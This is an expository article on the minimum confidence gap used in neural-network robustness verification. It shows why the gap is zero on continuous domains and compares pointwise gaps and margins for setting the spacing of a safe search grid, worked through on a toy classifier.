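# The minimum confidence gap for a class change in neural classifiers: definition, estimation and guaranteed bounds

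## Confidence scores, class boundaries and perturbed inputs

A neural classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes a confidence between 0 and 1 for each class and returns the class with the highest confidence. A classifier's minimum confidence gap for a class change is, roughly, the smallest possible difference between its confidence in an input's own class and its confidence in that same class for an input of another class. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) introduced the gap in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* as part of a proof. They wanted conditions under which no small change to an image could alter its class, and they used the gap to work out how finely one has to search the surrounding images before the search can stop.

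### From an input to a class

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a whole number from 0 to 255 for each colour channel, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A 28-by-28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit is then a list of 784 numbers, or a point in 784-dimensional space. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers using weights learned in training, then usually applies a simple non-linear function. The network's final output is one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number or zero.

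A function called softmax turns the logits into confidences. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give it in this form, where z_i is the logit of class i:

confidence of class i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum over all classes j of exp(z_j / T))

T is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and an image gets the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by the total gives confidences of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox, so the network returns "cat". Softmax confidences always add up to 1. Wicker and colleagues write N(x, c) for the confidence that network N gives class c on input x, so here N(x, cat) = 0.665.

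Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the predicted class is always the one with the largest logit. The differences between the confidences, however, depend on the scale of the logits. With the same three logits, raising the temperature to 2 lowers the confidence for cat to 0.506, while doubling the logits instead raises it to 0.867. The predicted class is "cat" in every case. Any figure for how far a confidence must move to change the class therefore applies to only one scaling of the scores, and a different temperature would give a different figure for a classifier that makes exactly the same decisions.

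The class boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest classes tie. With two classes, they can only tie at 0.5 each. With three, the top two can tie at a lower confidence. For example, logits of 1, 1 and 0 give them 0.422 each. A class with a confidence of 0.45 is therefore the predicted class if the other two have 0.30 and 0.25, but not if they have 0.50 and 0.05, so a single score is not enough to tell which side of a boundary an input is on.

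A toy classifier, small enough to check by hand, will serve as the running example. Its input x is one number between 0 and 1, and it has two classes, A and B. The logits are 1 − 2x for A and 2x − 1 for B. Putting these through softmax gives

N(x, A) = 1 / (1 + e^(4x − 2))

and N(x, B) is whatever remains up to 1.

| x | N(x, A) | N(x, B) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.769 | 0.231 | A |
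| 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.401 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | tie |
| 0.6 | 0.401 | 0.599 | B |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.881 | B |

The class boundary is the single point x = 0.5. In a real image classifier, the boundary is a complicated surface in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nobody can simply look up its location.

### Small changes to an input

A perturbation is a change to an input, and three distances are standard for measuring its size. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers in the input. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ distance is the largest absolute change to any single number.

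Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on whether we use the L1, L2 or L∞ distance. In the 784-number digit image, changing one pixel by 0.5 gives a perturbation of size 0.5 in all three distances. Changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a perturbation of size 7.84 in L1, 0.28 in L2 and 0.01 in L∞. The second perturbation is therefore much larger than the first in L1 but much smaller in L∞, so a claim that a classifier withstands "small" changes means little unless the distance is specified.

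The neighbourhood of an input is the set of all inputs within a stated distance d of it. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input inside that neighbourhood to which the network gives a different class. This definition compares the network's outputs at two points without reference to the correct class, so its link to correctness depends on the choice of d. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) explicitly assumes that the user picks a region small enough that a human would put everything in it into the same class. If the region is too wide, some of the adversarial examples in it will be images that really do belong to a different class and that the network has classified correctly.

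In practice, even very small regions can contain adversarial examples. Wicker and colleagues attacked the winning entry in a public contest for reading traffic lights from dashboard-camera pictures, a network with an accuracy above 90%. Each picture consists of 37,632 numbers, and changing an average of 4.85 of them was enough to change the class. This count of changed numbers is sometimes called L0. Wu and colleagues use it to compare attacks, but their guarantees do not extend to it. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. The high confidence on the altered picture did not indicate that a nearly identical picture belonged to another class.

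In the toy example, all three distances equal the absolute difference between two numbers. The inputs of class B begin just past 0.5, so a neighbourhood of x = 0.2 contains adversarial examples if d is above 0.3 and none if d is below 0.3.

### How fast a confidence can change

One can say more about a neighbourhood if there is a limit on how quickly the confidences vary. A Lipschitz constant is such a limit. Wu and colleagues assume that for each class c there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

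|N(x′, c) − N(x, c)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs in the chosen norm (the general word for a measure like L1, L2 or L∞). If L is 3, then moving the input by 0.1 can move the confidence by at most 0.3. The assumption is a mild one. Most common types of layer satisfy it, softmax included, and Wu and colleagues state that all networks with bounded inputs do.

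For the toy classifier, L can be found with school calculus. The slope of N(x, A) is −4 · N(x, A) · N(x, B), which is steepest where both confidences are 0.5. Its size there is 1, so L = 1. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) gives the same value through a general result, proving that confidences move at most half as far as the logits in every Lp norm from L1 to L∞. Each toy logit moves by 2 when x moves by 1, and half of 2 is 1. For real networks, finding a good value of L is a research problem.

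The inequality sets an upper bound on the change in confidence but no lower bound. In the toy example, L = 1 means that class A can lose at most 0.1 of confidence when the input moves from 0.2 to 0.3, and the actual loss is 0.079. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes the constant as a measure of worst-case sensitivity, and the worst case may be far from the input of interest. Any number larger than L also satisfies the inequality, so an overestimate is valid but can be too large to be useful. If the estimate is too small, any guarantee that relies on it may be false.

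### Testing and verification

One way to check whether a neighbourhood contains an adversarial example is to test it, by running the network on chosen inputs and looking at the classes it assigns. Many attacks choose these inputs by following the gradient, the direction in which the scores change fastest, to find a class change quickly. Finding an adversarial example settles the question, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists, however many inputs have been tried.

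Suppose we want to know whether the toy classifier outputs A everywhere within 0.35 of x = 0.2. A tester who tries 0.08, 0.20, 0.32 and 0.44 gets A four times but misses the inputs between 0.5 and 0.55, where the output is B. In one dimension, the tester can fix this by trying more points. This is infeasible for images, because a 784-pixel image has about 10^374 variants even if each pixel can only go up one grey level, go down one or stay the same.

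Verification means proving a claim about every input in a set. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form of the claim, which is that whenever the input lies in one stated set, the output lies in another. For robustness, the input set is a neighbourhood of the original input, and the output set contains every output that gives the same class as before. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) expresses robustness using the margin, which is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. The class stays the same throughout the neighbourhood exactly when the smallest margin in it is above zero.

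We can verify that the toy classifier assigns class A to all of the infinitely many inputs x from 0 to 0.45. For these inputs, 4x − 2 lies between −2 and −0.2, so N(x, A) lies between 0.550 and 0.881. The class is always A because these values are all above 0.5.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A verifier may also answer "unknown", so it can be sound without being complete. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. The paper also points out that an attack that reports "true" whenever it fails to find an adversarial example counts as complete, since it will find none when none exist. Such an attack is not sound, however, and safety requires soundness.

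A sound method can be incomplete because it bounds parts of a network separately. Suppose the toy network computed 4x − 2 as the sum of two pieces, 6x − 2 and −2x. For x from 0 to 0.45, the first piece lies between −2 and 0.7, and the second between −0.9 and 0. A verifier that bounds the pieces separately must allow for a sum as high as 0.7, although no x in that range produces it. A sum of 0.7 would put the confidence in A at 0.332, so the verifier must return "unknown" for the property proved above. Real networks have thousands of such pieces, and much of the work in verification goes into recovering the precision lost by bounding them separately.

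*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual competition, which shows how much computation such proofs can require. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. One set of test problems uses classifiers that were trained to make proofs possible. One of these classifiers, which sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, gets 83.54% of test images right. Its certified accuracy, the share of images that it classifies correctly and that are provably stable under perturbations of size 2/255, is 66.04%. On another 6.58% of the images, a leading verifier reached its 1,000-second limit without an answer. Troxell and colleagues observe that attacks often expose fragile inputs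 quickly, and that the hard cases are those where no adversarial example exists and a verifier has to prove this.

Even a sound verifier usually proves properties of an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds at every step. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which evaluates to 0 in single-precision arithmetic and 1 in double. They built networks that exploit such differences, and the verifiers they tested failed to bound the networks' behaviour once deployed.

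### How far a confidence must move

At x = 0.2, the toy classifier gives A a confidence of 0.769. The class cannot change to B until that confidence falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.269. At x = 0.4, the required drop is only 0.099. We can calculate these drops directly because we know the formula and there are only two classes. For a network with a thousand classes and an unknown boundary, we need another way to find how much a confidence must move before the class can change.

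Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certifying systems in safety-critical uses. Test results alone cannot provide them because there are always untested inputs between the tested ones. If we knew that the class cannot change unless the confidence moves by at least some fixed amount, we could combine that minimum with the Lipschitz inequality, which limits how far the confidence can move over a given distance. A single tested input would then determine the class of every input sufficiently close to it, so a finite number of tests, spaced closely enough, could cover a whole neighbourhood and count as a proof.

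## What the minimum confidence gap measures, and when it is zero

Wicker and colleagues proposed a single number, ℓ, for the least that a confidence must move before the class can change. If N(x) stands for the class that network N predicts on input x, their definition is

ℓ = min { |N(x′, N(x)) − N(x, N(x))| : x and x′ in D, N(x′) ≠ N(x) }

where D is the domain, the set of all inputs that the network accepts. To find ℓ, one would go through every pair of inputs that the network puts into different classes. For each pair, one takes the class of the first input, x, and compares the network's confidence in that class at x and at x′. The absolute difference is the confidence gap of the pair, and ℓ is the smallest gap over all pairs.

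### One class at two inputs

The toy classifier puts x = 0.2 in class A and x′ = 0.6 in class B. Its confidence in A is 0.769 at 0.2 and 0.401 at 0.6, so this pair has a gap of about 0.37. The inputs 0.4 and 0.6 are also in different classes, and their gap is only about 0.20.

Both confidences in a gap belong to the same class, so the gap differs from the difference between the top two confidences at one input and from the change in the highest confidence between inputs. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses the change in the highest confidence as one measure of how stable a prediction is, and notes that it can be close to 0 even when the class changes. Suppose a network gives a photograph 0.7 for cat and a slightly altered copy 0.7 for dog. The highest confidence is unchanged, but the confidence gap is at least 0.4,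 because cat can have no more than 0.3 on the altered copy.

The definition puts no limit on the distance between x and x′. A clear photograph of a cat and a field of random noise count as a pair if the network gives them different classes. Since ℓ is the smallest gap over all pairs, one unusual pair anywhere in the domain can lower it.

### Why the gap is zero on a continuous domain

Wicker and colleagues treat each number in an image as a real number between 0 and 1. This makes the domain connected (all in one piece), because the straight line between any two images stays inside it. Repeated halving is enough to prove that, on such a domain, the gap can be made as small as we like for every network that assigns at least two classes and whose confidences vary continuously (without jumps).

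1. Take an input a of some class c and an input b of any other class.
2. Run the network on the midpoint between them. If the midpoint is in class c, let it replace a. Otherwise, let it replace b.
3. Now a is still in class c and b is still outside it, but the distance between them has halved.
4. After k rounds, the distance is the original distance divided by 2^k. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the confidence in c, the gap between a and b is at most L times that distance.
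5. This limit falls below any positive number once k is large enough, so no positive number can be the smallest gap.

For the toy classifier, we can start at 0.2 and 0.9, where the gap is about 0.60. The first four midpoints are 0.55, 0.375, 0.4625 and 0.50625, which the network classifies as B, A, A and B. That leaves 0.4625 and 0.50625, where the confidences in A are 0.537 and 0.494, so the gap is 0.044. After ten rounds, the gap is below 0.0007.

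*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a similar argument along a line to show that any classifier on real-valued inputs that predicts more than one class has inputs of different classes arbitrarily close together. That result is only about classes, but if the confidences are also continuous, two almost identical inputs must have almost the same confidence in c, so the minimum gap is zero.

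The "min" in the definition should be an infimum, which is the greatest number that no gap falls below. Every pair in the toy classifier has a gap above zero, but the gaps get arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no smallest gap and ℓ, the infimum, is 0. With three or more classes, a pair can have a gap of exactly 0, as shown below, and ℓ is then also 0.

The result holds on any connected domain, so the straight lines are only a convenience. Suppose ℓ were positive. By continuity, every input has a region around it where the confidence in c differs from its value at that input by less than ℓ. If the input is in class c, its whole region must be too, since otherwise some pair would have a gap below ℓ. Likewise, if the input is outside class c, so is its whole region. The domain would then split into two disjoint open sets, which is impossible for a connected set. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework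 for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same fact to prove that a classifier on a box of real-valued inputs is a continuous map into its list of classes only if it gives every input the same class.

A positive ℓ on a connected domain therefore requires a jump in the confidences. For example, a network that ends in a hard threshold can give class A a confidence of 0.8 when x is below 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise. Its ℓ is 0.6, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The confidence falls by 0.6 between x = 0.499 and x = 0.501, a distance of 0.002, so L must be at least 300, and this lower bound grows without limit as the two points move closer together on either side of 0.5.

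This is a problem for Wicker and colleagues' safety theorem, which assumes a finite Lipschitz constant and a grid spacing that is above zero but no larger than a fixed multiple of ℓ. If their domain consists of real-valued images, as they write it, then ℓ is 0 and no spacing qualifies, so the theorem would still be true but would never apply.

Pairs with tiny gaps are easy to find in practice. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) describes a search for the flip point nearest to an input, where a flip point is any point on the class boundary. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) applies the search to images, and *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) reports that one search took less than a second on a 2017 laptop for its examples. The optimisation may miss the nearest flip point, but any flip point is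 enough here, because inputs just on either side of it get different classes with almost no confidence gap.

### Restricting the set of inputs

The proof needs a connected domain, so ℓ can be positive if we remove some of the inputs. Suppose the toy classifier only receives inputs from 0 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 1. The closest pair is then 0.4 and 0.6, and ℓ is about 0.20. The Lipschitz constant is still finite, so both of the theorem's conditions hold. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves the related result that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can separate two classes without errors if their inputs lie more than some fixed distance apart.

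An adversarial example need not be a natural photograph. It can lie in the space between natural photographs of cats and those of dogs, which may well be some distance apart. We removed that space from the domain, so the resulting value of ℓ doesn't apply to perturbed inputs that land there. Some classifiers instead keep the space in the domain and assign inputs there to a separate reject class.

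Digital images provide a more natural restriction. With 8 bits per number, neighbouring pixel values are 1/255 apart after rescaling, so the toy classifier has 256 possible inputs. The class changes between 127/255 and 128/255. The confidences in A at these two inputs are 0.50196 and 0.49804, so ℓ is about 0.0039 (or about 0.0020 at a softmax temperature of 2). This is a true minimum because there are only finitely many pairs of inputs. With two classes and finitely many inputs, ℓ is always positive, since the confidence in A is at least 0.5 on one side of the boundary and below 0.5 on the other (if ties go to A).

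The value can't be large, because we can turn any 8-bit image into any other by changing one number by one level at a time. If the two images are in different classes, the class must change at some step. The images on either side of that step are 1/255 apart in the L1, L2 and L∞ distances, so their gap is at most L/255. For the toy classifier, L is 1, so this bound is 0.00392, and ℓ is just below it. Izza and Marques-Silva make the corresponding point about distances. When inputs come in discrete steps, their negative results apply again once the allowed perturbation is at least one step.

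For real images, ℓ is likely to be far below L/255. A 28-by-28 greyscale picture has about 10^1888 possible 8-bit versions, and the minimum is taken over every pair of them in different classes, not only over neighbours. Even with two classes, a few of these pictures probably have confidences extremely close to 1/2 on either side. With ten classes, two unrelated pictures can bring ℓ to zero or near it. For example, a weakly recognised 3 may get a confidence of 0.42 for the class "3", and a picture of a 5 may also get 0.42 for "3". This match does not show whether a small change to the first picture could change its class.

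A third restriction is to require both x and x′ to lie in the neighbourhood we want to verify. This does not help with real-valued inputs. The neighbourhood is connected, so if it contains two classes, the halving argument applies within it and ℓ is 0. If it contains only one class, there are no pairs to take a minimum over, and ℓ is undefined (some conventions would set it to infinity). For the toy classifier around x = 0.2, ℓ is 0 when d = 0.35 and undefined when d = 0.25. To know which case applies, we would need to know whether the neighbourhood contains a class change, which is what ℓ was supposed to help us find out.

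### Holding one input fixed

The zero arises because x and x′ can both move towards the boundary. If we fix x and let only x′ vary, we get the pointwise gap ℓ(x), the infimum of |N(x′, c) − N(x, c)| over all inputs x′ outside the class c of x.

The pointwise gap has a simple lower bound:

ℓ(x) ≥ N(x, c) − 1/2

This is because, at any x′ of another class, the confidence in that class is at least as high as the confidence in c. The two add up to at most 1, so the confidence in c is at most 1/2. It therefore drops by at least N(x, c) − 1/2 from x to x′. The argument doesn't require continuity or a Lipschitz constant, and we can calculate the bound by running the network once, on x.

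In the toy classifier, the bound is exact. Class B begins where the confidence in A falls below 1/2, so ℓ(0.2) is 0.269 and ℓ(0.4) is 0.099, the same drops we calculated from the formula earlier. With more classes, the gap can be larger than the bound. Suppose a network with K classes is continuous on a connected domain. Any path from x to another class must cross a boundary where c ties for first place, and a class that ties for first among K has a confidence of at least 1/K. So if N(x, c) is above 1/2, ℓ(x) is at most N(x, c) − 1/K. For an input with a confidence of 0.9 in a ten-class network, the pointwise gap is between 0.4 and 0.8.

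When the winning confidence is 1/2 or less, the bound is zero or negative and gives no information. This happens often enough to matter in networks with many classes. Wicker and colleagues attacked VGG16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. After 113 changes to a picture of a great white shark, the network returned a different species of shark with 42% confidence. After 287 changes to a picture of a pinwheel, it returned "radio telescope" with only 21% confidence, which gives a bound of −0.29. These examples are relevant because a search of a neighbourhood also has to run the network on altered images.

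Robustness can be certified for a fixed input x, even though no certificate can cover every possible input, because some inputs lie on or next to the class boundary. The conclusion of Izza and Marques-Silva that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile" is therefore right for certificates meant to cover every input, but too strong for a certificate about one named input. In one of their examples, a standard toolkit learns a classifier with a single numeric input whose class changes at about 0.6946. The classifier isn't stable within any distance of that point, but at the training point 0.7 it is stable within a distance of about 0.0054. Similarly, the toy classifier returns A everywhere within 0.25 of 0.2, even if it is unstable at 0.5.

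We could also take the smallest pointwise gap over a finite list of inputs, such as a set of test images, while still letting x′ range over the whole domain. The result is positive if every input on the list has a confidence above 1/2, but the least confident input limits how large the gap can be. For the toy inputs 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the smallest pointwise gap is 0.099, and adding 0.49 to the list lowers it to 0.010.

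### The margin between the top two classes

Even at a fixed x, monitoring the confidence in only one class can miss a class change. Suppose a network gives an image 0.40 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.25 for fox, and gives an altered copy 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. The class changes from cat to dog, but the 0.10 that dog gained came from fox. The confidence in cat stays at 0.40, so the gap is 0.

The gap depends on the order of the pair. If x is the altered copy, its class is dog, and the confidence in dog differs by 0.10 between the two images. The definition of ℓ includes both orders, so the gap of 0 from the other order counts.

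Wu and colleagues, who extended the work of Wicker and colleagues, use the margin instead, which they write as a function of an input x and a class c:

g(x, c) = min over c′ ≠ c of { N(x, c) − N(x, c′) }

When c is the predicted class, we can write g(x). The margin involves only one input, so we can calculate it with a single run of the network. The first image above has a margin of 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. If we keep c as cat for the altered copy, the margin is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, which is negative because the predicted class is no longer cat. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) likewise defines the decision region of a class as the set of inputs where that class's score minus the best rival score is positive.

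When the class changes, the absolute changes in the winner's score and some rival's score must add up to at least the margin. Kalita and Singh prove this for logits, and the same reasoning works for confidences. Before the change, the winner leads every rival by at least the margin. Afterwards, some rival has caught up or overtaken it, so the two scores together must have moved enough to close that lead. In the cat example, the changes are 0 and 0.10, which add up to more than the margin of 0.05.

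*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that the smallest score change that produces a tie has the winner and the runner-up meet halfway. For cat and dog, both scores move by 0.025 and meet at 0.375. At least one score must move by half the margin or more to reach a tie, but the margin doesn't determine which one. A guarantee based on the margin therefore has to limit the movement of the rival scores as well as the winner's, whereas ℓ was meant to need a limit only for the winner.

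With only two classes, half the margin equals N(x, c) − 1/2, because the confidence in B is 1 minus the confidence in A. At x = 0.2, the toy classifier has a margin of about 0.54, twice the pointwise gap of 0.269. With more classes, half the margin is at least as large as N(x, c) − 1/2, and it is larger whenever the remaining confidence is spread over several rivals. For example, an input with confidences of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 has a margin of 0.15, but its 1/2 bound is −0.05. The margin is positive at every input off the boundary, including those where the 1/2 bound fails.

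The margin doesn't provide a useful minimum for the whole domain either, because it shrinks to zero as the input approaches the boundary, so its infimum over a connected domain is again 0. Wu and colleagues avoid this by calculating a separate margin at each input in a finite grid. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) also uses the margin to set the spacing of a grid, but calculates it from logits, where it can exceed 1 (the toy classifier's logit margin at 0.2 is 1.2). Huang's lecture slides, *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, present the version with confidences. Another approach is to look for the minimal robust confidence, a margin high enough that no allowed perturbation can change the class of any input that has it.

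The table compares these quantities for a continuous network and gives their values for the toy classifier.

| Quantity | Fixed | Varies | Can it be positive? | Toy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ on a connected domain | Nothing | x and x′ | No | 0 |
| ℓ on a domain in separate pieces | The pieces | x and x′ within them | Yes | About 0.20 for 0–0.4 and 0.6–1 |
| ℓ on 8-bit inputs | The 256 levels | x and x′ on those levels | Always with two classes; not always with more | 0.0039 |
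| ℓ in a neighbourhood (real-valued inputs) | The centre and d | x and x′ inside it | No: 0 with a class change, undefined without one | Around 0.2: 0 for d = 0.35, undefined for d = 0.25 |
| Pointwise gap ℓ(x) | x | x′ | Always if N(x, c) is above 1/2; not always otherwise | 0.269 at x = 0.2 |
| Margin g(x) | x | The rival class | Yes, except on the boundary | About 0.54 at x = 0.2 |
| Smallest margin on a connected domain | Nothing | x and the rival class | No | 0 |

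## How the gap sets the spacing of a safe search grid

A search can run a network on only finitely many inputs, and the class may change between them. Wicker and colleagues wanted to use ℓ to space the inputs closely enough to rule this out.

The search grid contains every input in the neighbourhood that can be reached from the original input x by changing each of its numbers only in whole steps of a fixed size τ, the grid spacing. For the toy classifier at x = 0.2 with τ = 0.05, the grid inputs are 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and so on upwards, and 0.15, 0.1 and so on downwards, within the neighbourhood. The tester in the earlier example, who missed the class B inputs between 0.5 and 0.55, used a grid with τ = 0.12 and had no rule for choosing a finer one.

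### Misclassification aggregators

Wicker and colleagues call an input z a misclassification aggregator, with respect to a distance β, if whenever z has the same class as x, so does every input within β of z. Running the network on z alone therefore shows whether any input within that distance has a different class from x.

For x = 0.2 in the toy classifier, 0.4 is an aggregator with respect to 0.05, because the inputs from 0.35 to 0.45 are all in class A. It is not an aggregator with respect to 0.15, because 0.55 is in class B. The input 0.6 is an aggregator with respect to every distance, because it is already misclassified and the definition places no conditions on misclassified inputs.

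If every grid input is an aggregator with respect to β and has the same class as x, and the balls of radius β around the grid inputs cover the neighbourhood, then the neighbourhood contains no adversarial examples. Wicker and colleagues take β = τ/2 in L1 distance and use ℓ to guarantee the aggregator property. Their theorem is that if L is a Lipschitz constant in L1, τ is at most 2ℓ/L, and a complete search finds no adversarial example on the grid, then there is none in the neighbourhood.

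1. Take any grid input z with the same class c as x, and any input y within τ/2 of z.
2. By the Lipschitz inequality, the confidence in c differs between z and y by less than L · τ/2. (Wicker and colleagues use a strict inequality here. With the usual "at most", τ has to be strictly below 2ℓ/L.)
3. Since τ is at most 2ℓ/L, L · τ/2 is at most ℓ. The confidence gap between z and y is therefore below ℓ.
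4. If y had a different class from z, their gap would be one of those over which ℓ is the minimum, so it would be at least ℓ. This contradicts step 3, so y is also in class c, and z is an aggregator.
5. Every input in the neighbourhood lies within τ/2 of some grid input. The search found all the grid inputs to be in class c, so the whole neighbourhood is in class c.

The theorem works on the toy classifier when its inputs are restricted to 0–0.4 and 0.6–1. In that case ℓ is about 0.197 and L is 1, so any spacing up to 0.39 is small enough. To check every input within 0.2 of x = 0.2, we can take τ = 0.2 and run the network on 0, 0.2 and 0.4. All three are in class A, and the balls of radius 0.1 around them cover every input from 0 to 0.4, so these three runs prove that the whole interval is in class A.

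### Where the theorem breaks down

Real-valued images form a connected domain, so ℓ is 0 for any continuous network with at least two classes. The rule then requires a grid spacing of at most 0, which is impossible.

On 8-bit images, ℓ can be positive, but some pair of images one pixel level apart differs in class, so ℓ is at most L/255. Therefore 2ℓ/L is at most 2/255, or two pixel levels. With a spacing of one level, every 8-bit image in the neighbourhood is a grid input, so a complete search checks them all and needs no theorem. The toy classifier is limited to this spacing because its 2ℓ/L is just below 2/255. A spacing of two levels would qualify only if L were exactly tight for the pair that differs in class. Even then, the balls would cover only images that differ from a grid image by one level in one pixel, and would miss any image that is one level off the grid in two pixels.

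This last problem also arises for inputs other than 8-bit images. Step 5 is the claim that L1 balls of radius τ/2 around the grid inputs cover the neighbourhood, and Wicker and colleagues say only that this follows from the definitions. The claim is true when the input is a single number (apart from a possible sliver at the edge), but false for two or more numbers. In two dimensions, the centre of a grid square is τ/2 from each corner both horizontally and vertically, so its L1 distance from every corner is τ, twice the radius of the balls. The balls are diamonds that touch at the midpoints of the square's sides and cover half of its area. In n dimensions they cover 1/n! of the volume, which for a 784-number digit image is less than one part in 10^1930.

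The holes make the theorem false on some domains where ℓ is positive. One such domain consists of the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) of a square and its centre (0.5, 0.5). If a network gives class A a confidence of 0.9 at each corner and 0.1 at the centre, with class B getting the rest, then ℓ is 0.8. The centre is at an L1 distance of 1 from each corner, so L is also 0.8, and the rule allows any spacing up to 2. With τ = 1, the grid inputs within a distance of 1 of (0, 0) are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). All three are in class A, so by the theorem the neighbourhood is safe, but it also contains the centre, which is in class B.

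Wicker and colleagues mention that another distance can replace L1, provided the balls still cover the neighbourhood. L∞ balls of radius τ/2 are cubes that fit together without holes, so using L∞ for both the balls and the Lipschitz constant repairs step 5, but it doesn't fix the problem with ℓ.

### A margin at every grid input

Wu and colleagues changed the argument by enlarging the balls to cover the neighbourhood and replacing the single number ℓ with the margin at each grid input.

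Every number in an input is within τ/2 of the nearest grid value. For an input made up of n numbers, the farthest that any point can be from the nearest grid input in the Lk distance is therefore

r = ½ (n τ^k)^(1/k)

which is the distance from the centre of a grid cell to its corner. We can call r the cover radius.

| Distance | Cover radius | For a digit image (n = 784) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | nτ/2 | 392τ |
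| L2 | √n · τ/2 | 14τ |
| L∞ | τ/2 | τ/2 |

(A grid that stops exactly at the edge of the neighbourhood can still leave a thin strip uncovered if d is not a multiple of τ. A few grid inputs just outside the neighbourhood fix this.)

To find when a grid input z of class c is an aggregator with respect to r, we can follow c's lead over a rival class c′ as the input moves from z to some y within r. Each class has its own Lipschitz constant, L_c or L_c′. The confidence in c can fall by at most L_c · r, and the confidence in c′ can rise by at most L_c′ · r. The lead at z is at least the margin g(z), so the lead at y is at least

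g(z) − (L_c + L_c′) · r

No rival can overtake c as long as this is not negative for any c′. The condition is therefore

r ≤ g(z) / max over c′ ≠ c of (L_c + L_c′)

Huang's slides give the same condition with both sides doubled, since they use the full diagonal of a grid cell instead of half of it. The condition no longer includes ℓ. It can hold on a continuous domain because the margin is positive everywhere except on the class boundary.

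In the toy classifier with x = 0.2, d = 0.25 and τ = 0.05, both Lipschitz constants are 1 and r is 0.025, so each grid input needs a margin of at least 0.05. The ten grid inputs run from 0 to 0.45, and the smallest margin is 0.0997, at 0.45. All ten pass, which proves that every input in the neighbourhood is in class A. Extending the neighbourhood towards the boundary takes more computation because the grid must be finer. At d = 0.29, the smallest margin is 0.020, and τ can be no larger than that. At d = 0.299, the limit is 0.002.

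Wu and colleagues use the condition to measure how far away the nearest adversarial example is. I will call this distance the true safe radius, and the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid the grid radius. Their main theorem states that if the condition holds at every grid input, then

grid radius − r ≤ true safe radius ≤ grid radius

The upper bound holds because an adversarial example on the grid is still an adversarial example. For the lower bound, let y be the nearest adversarial example to x, whether or not it is on the grid. Some grid input z lies within r of y. If z had the same class as x, then y would too, because z is an aggregator. So z is adversarial, and it is at most r farther from x than y is.

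### Regions that contain a class change

The theorem's condition must hold at every grid input, including the misclassified ones. A region that contains a class change almost never meets this requirement.

Suppose that it does. At least one grid input must be misclassified, because otherwise the condition would put the whole region in the class of x. If we move from x to the misclassified input one grid step at a time, we must pass two neighbours z and z′ with different classes. Their midpoint is τ/2 from each, and r is never less than τ/2. The condition at z therefore ensures that no class has higher confidence than the class of z at the midpoint, and the condition at z′ ensures the same for the class of z′, so the two classes must tie there. In L1 and L2, a tie is impossible when each input has two or more numbers, because r is then larger than τ/2 and each class would have to be strictly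 ahead of the other. In L∞, a tie is possible only if the confidences change at the fastest rate that the Lipschitz constants allow, all the way from z to z′.

As stated, the theorem bounds the distance to the nearest adversarial example only in regions that don't contain one, apart from these exact ties.

The condition is needed only at grid inputs that have the class of x, because misclassified grid inputs are aggregators by definition. The proof of the error bound still holds under this weaker requirement. In the toy classifier with x = 0.2 and τ = 0.19, the last grid input in class A is 0.39. Its margin is 0.217, which meets the requirement of 0.19. The next grid input, 0.58, is in class B, so the grid radius is 0.38. The true safe radius is 0.3, which lies within the theorem's bounds of 0.285 and 0.38.

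This success depends on where the grid points happen to fall. If we halve τ to 0.095, the finer grid fails because it includes the input 0.485, which is closer to the boundary and has a margin of only 0.030, less than the required 0.095.

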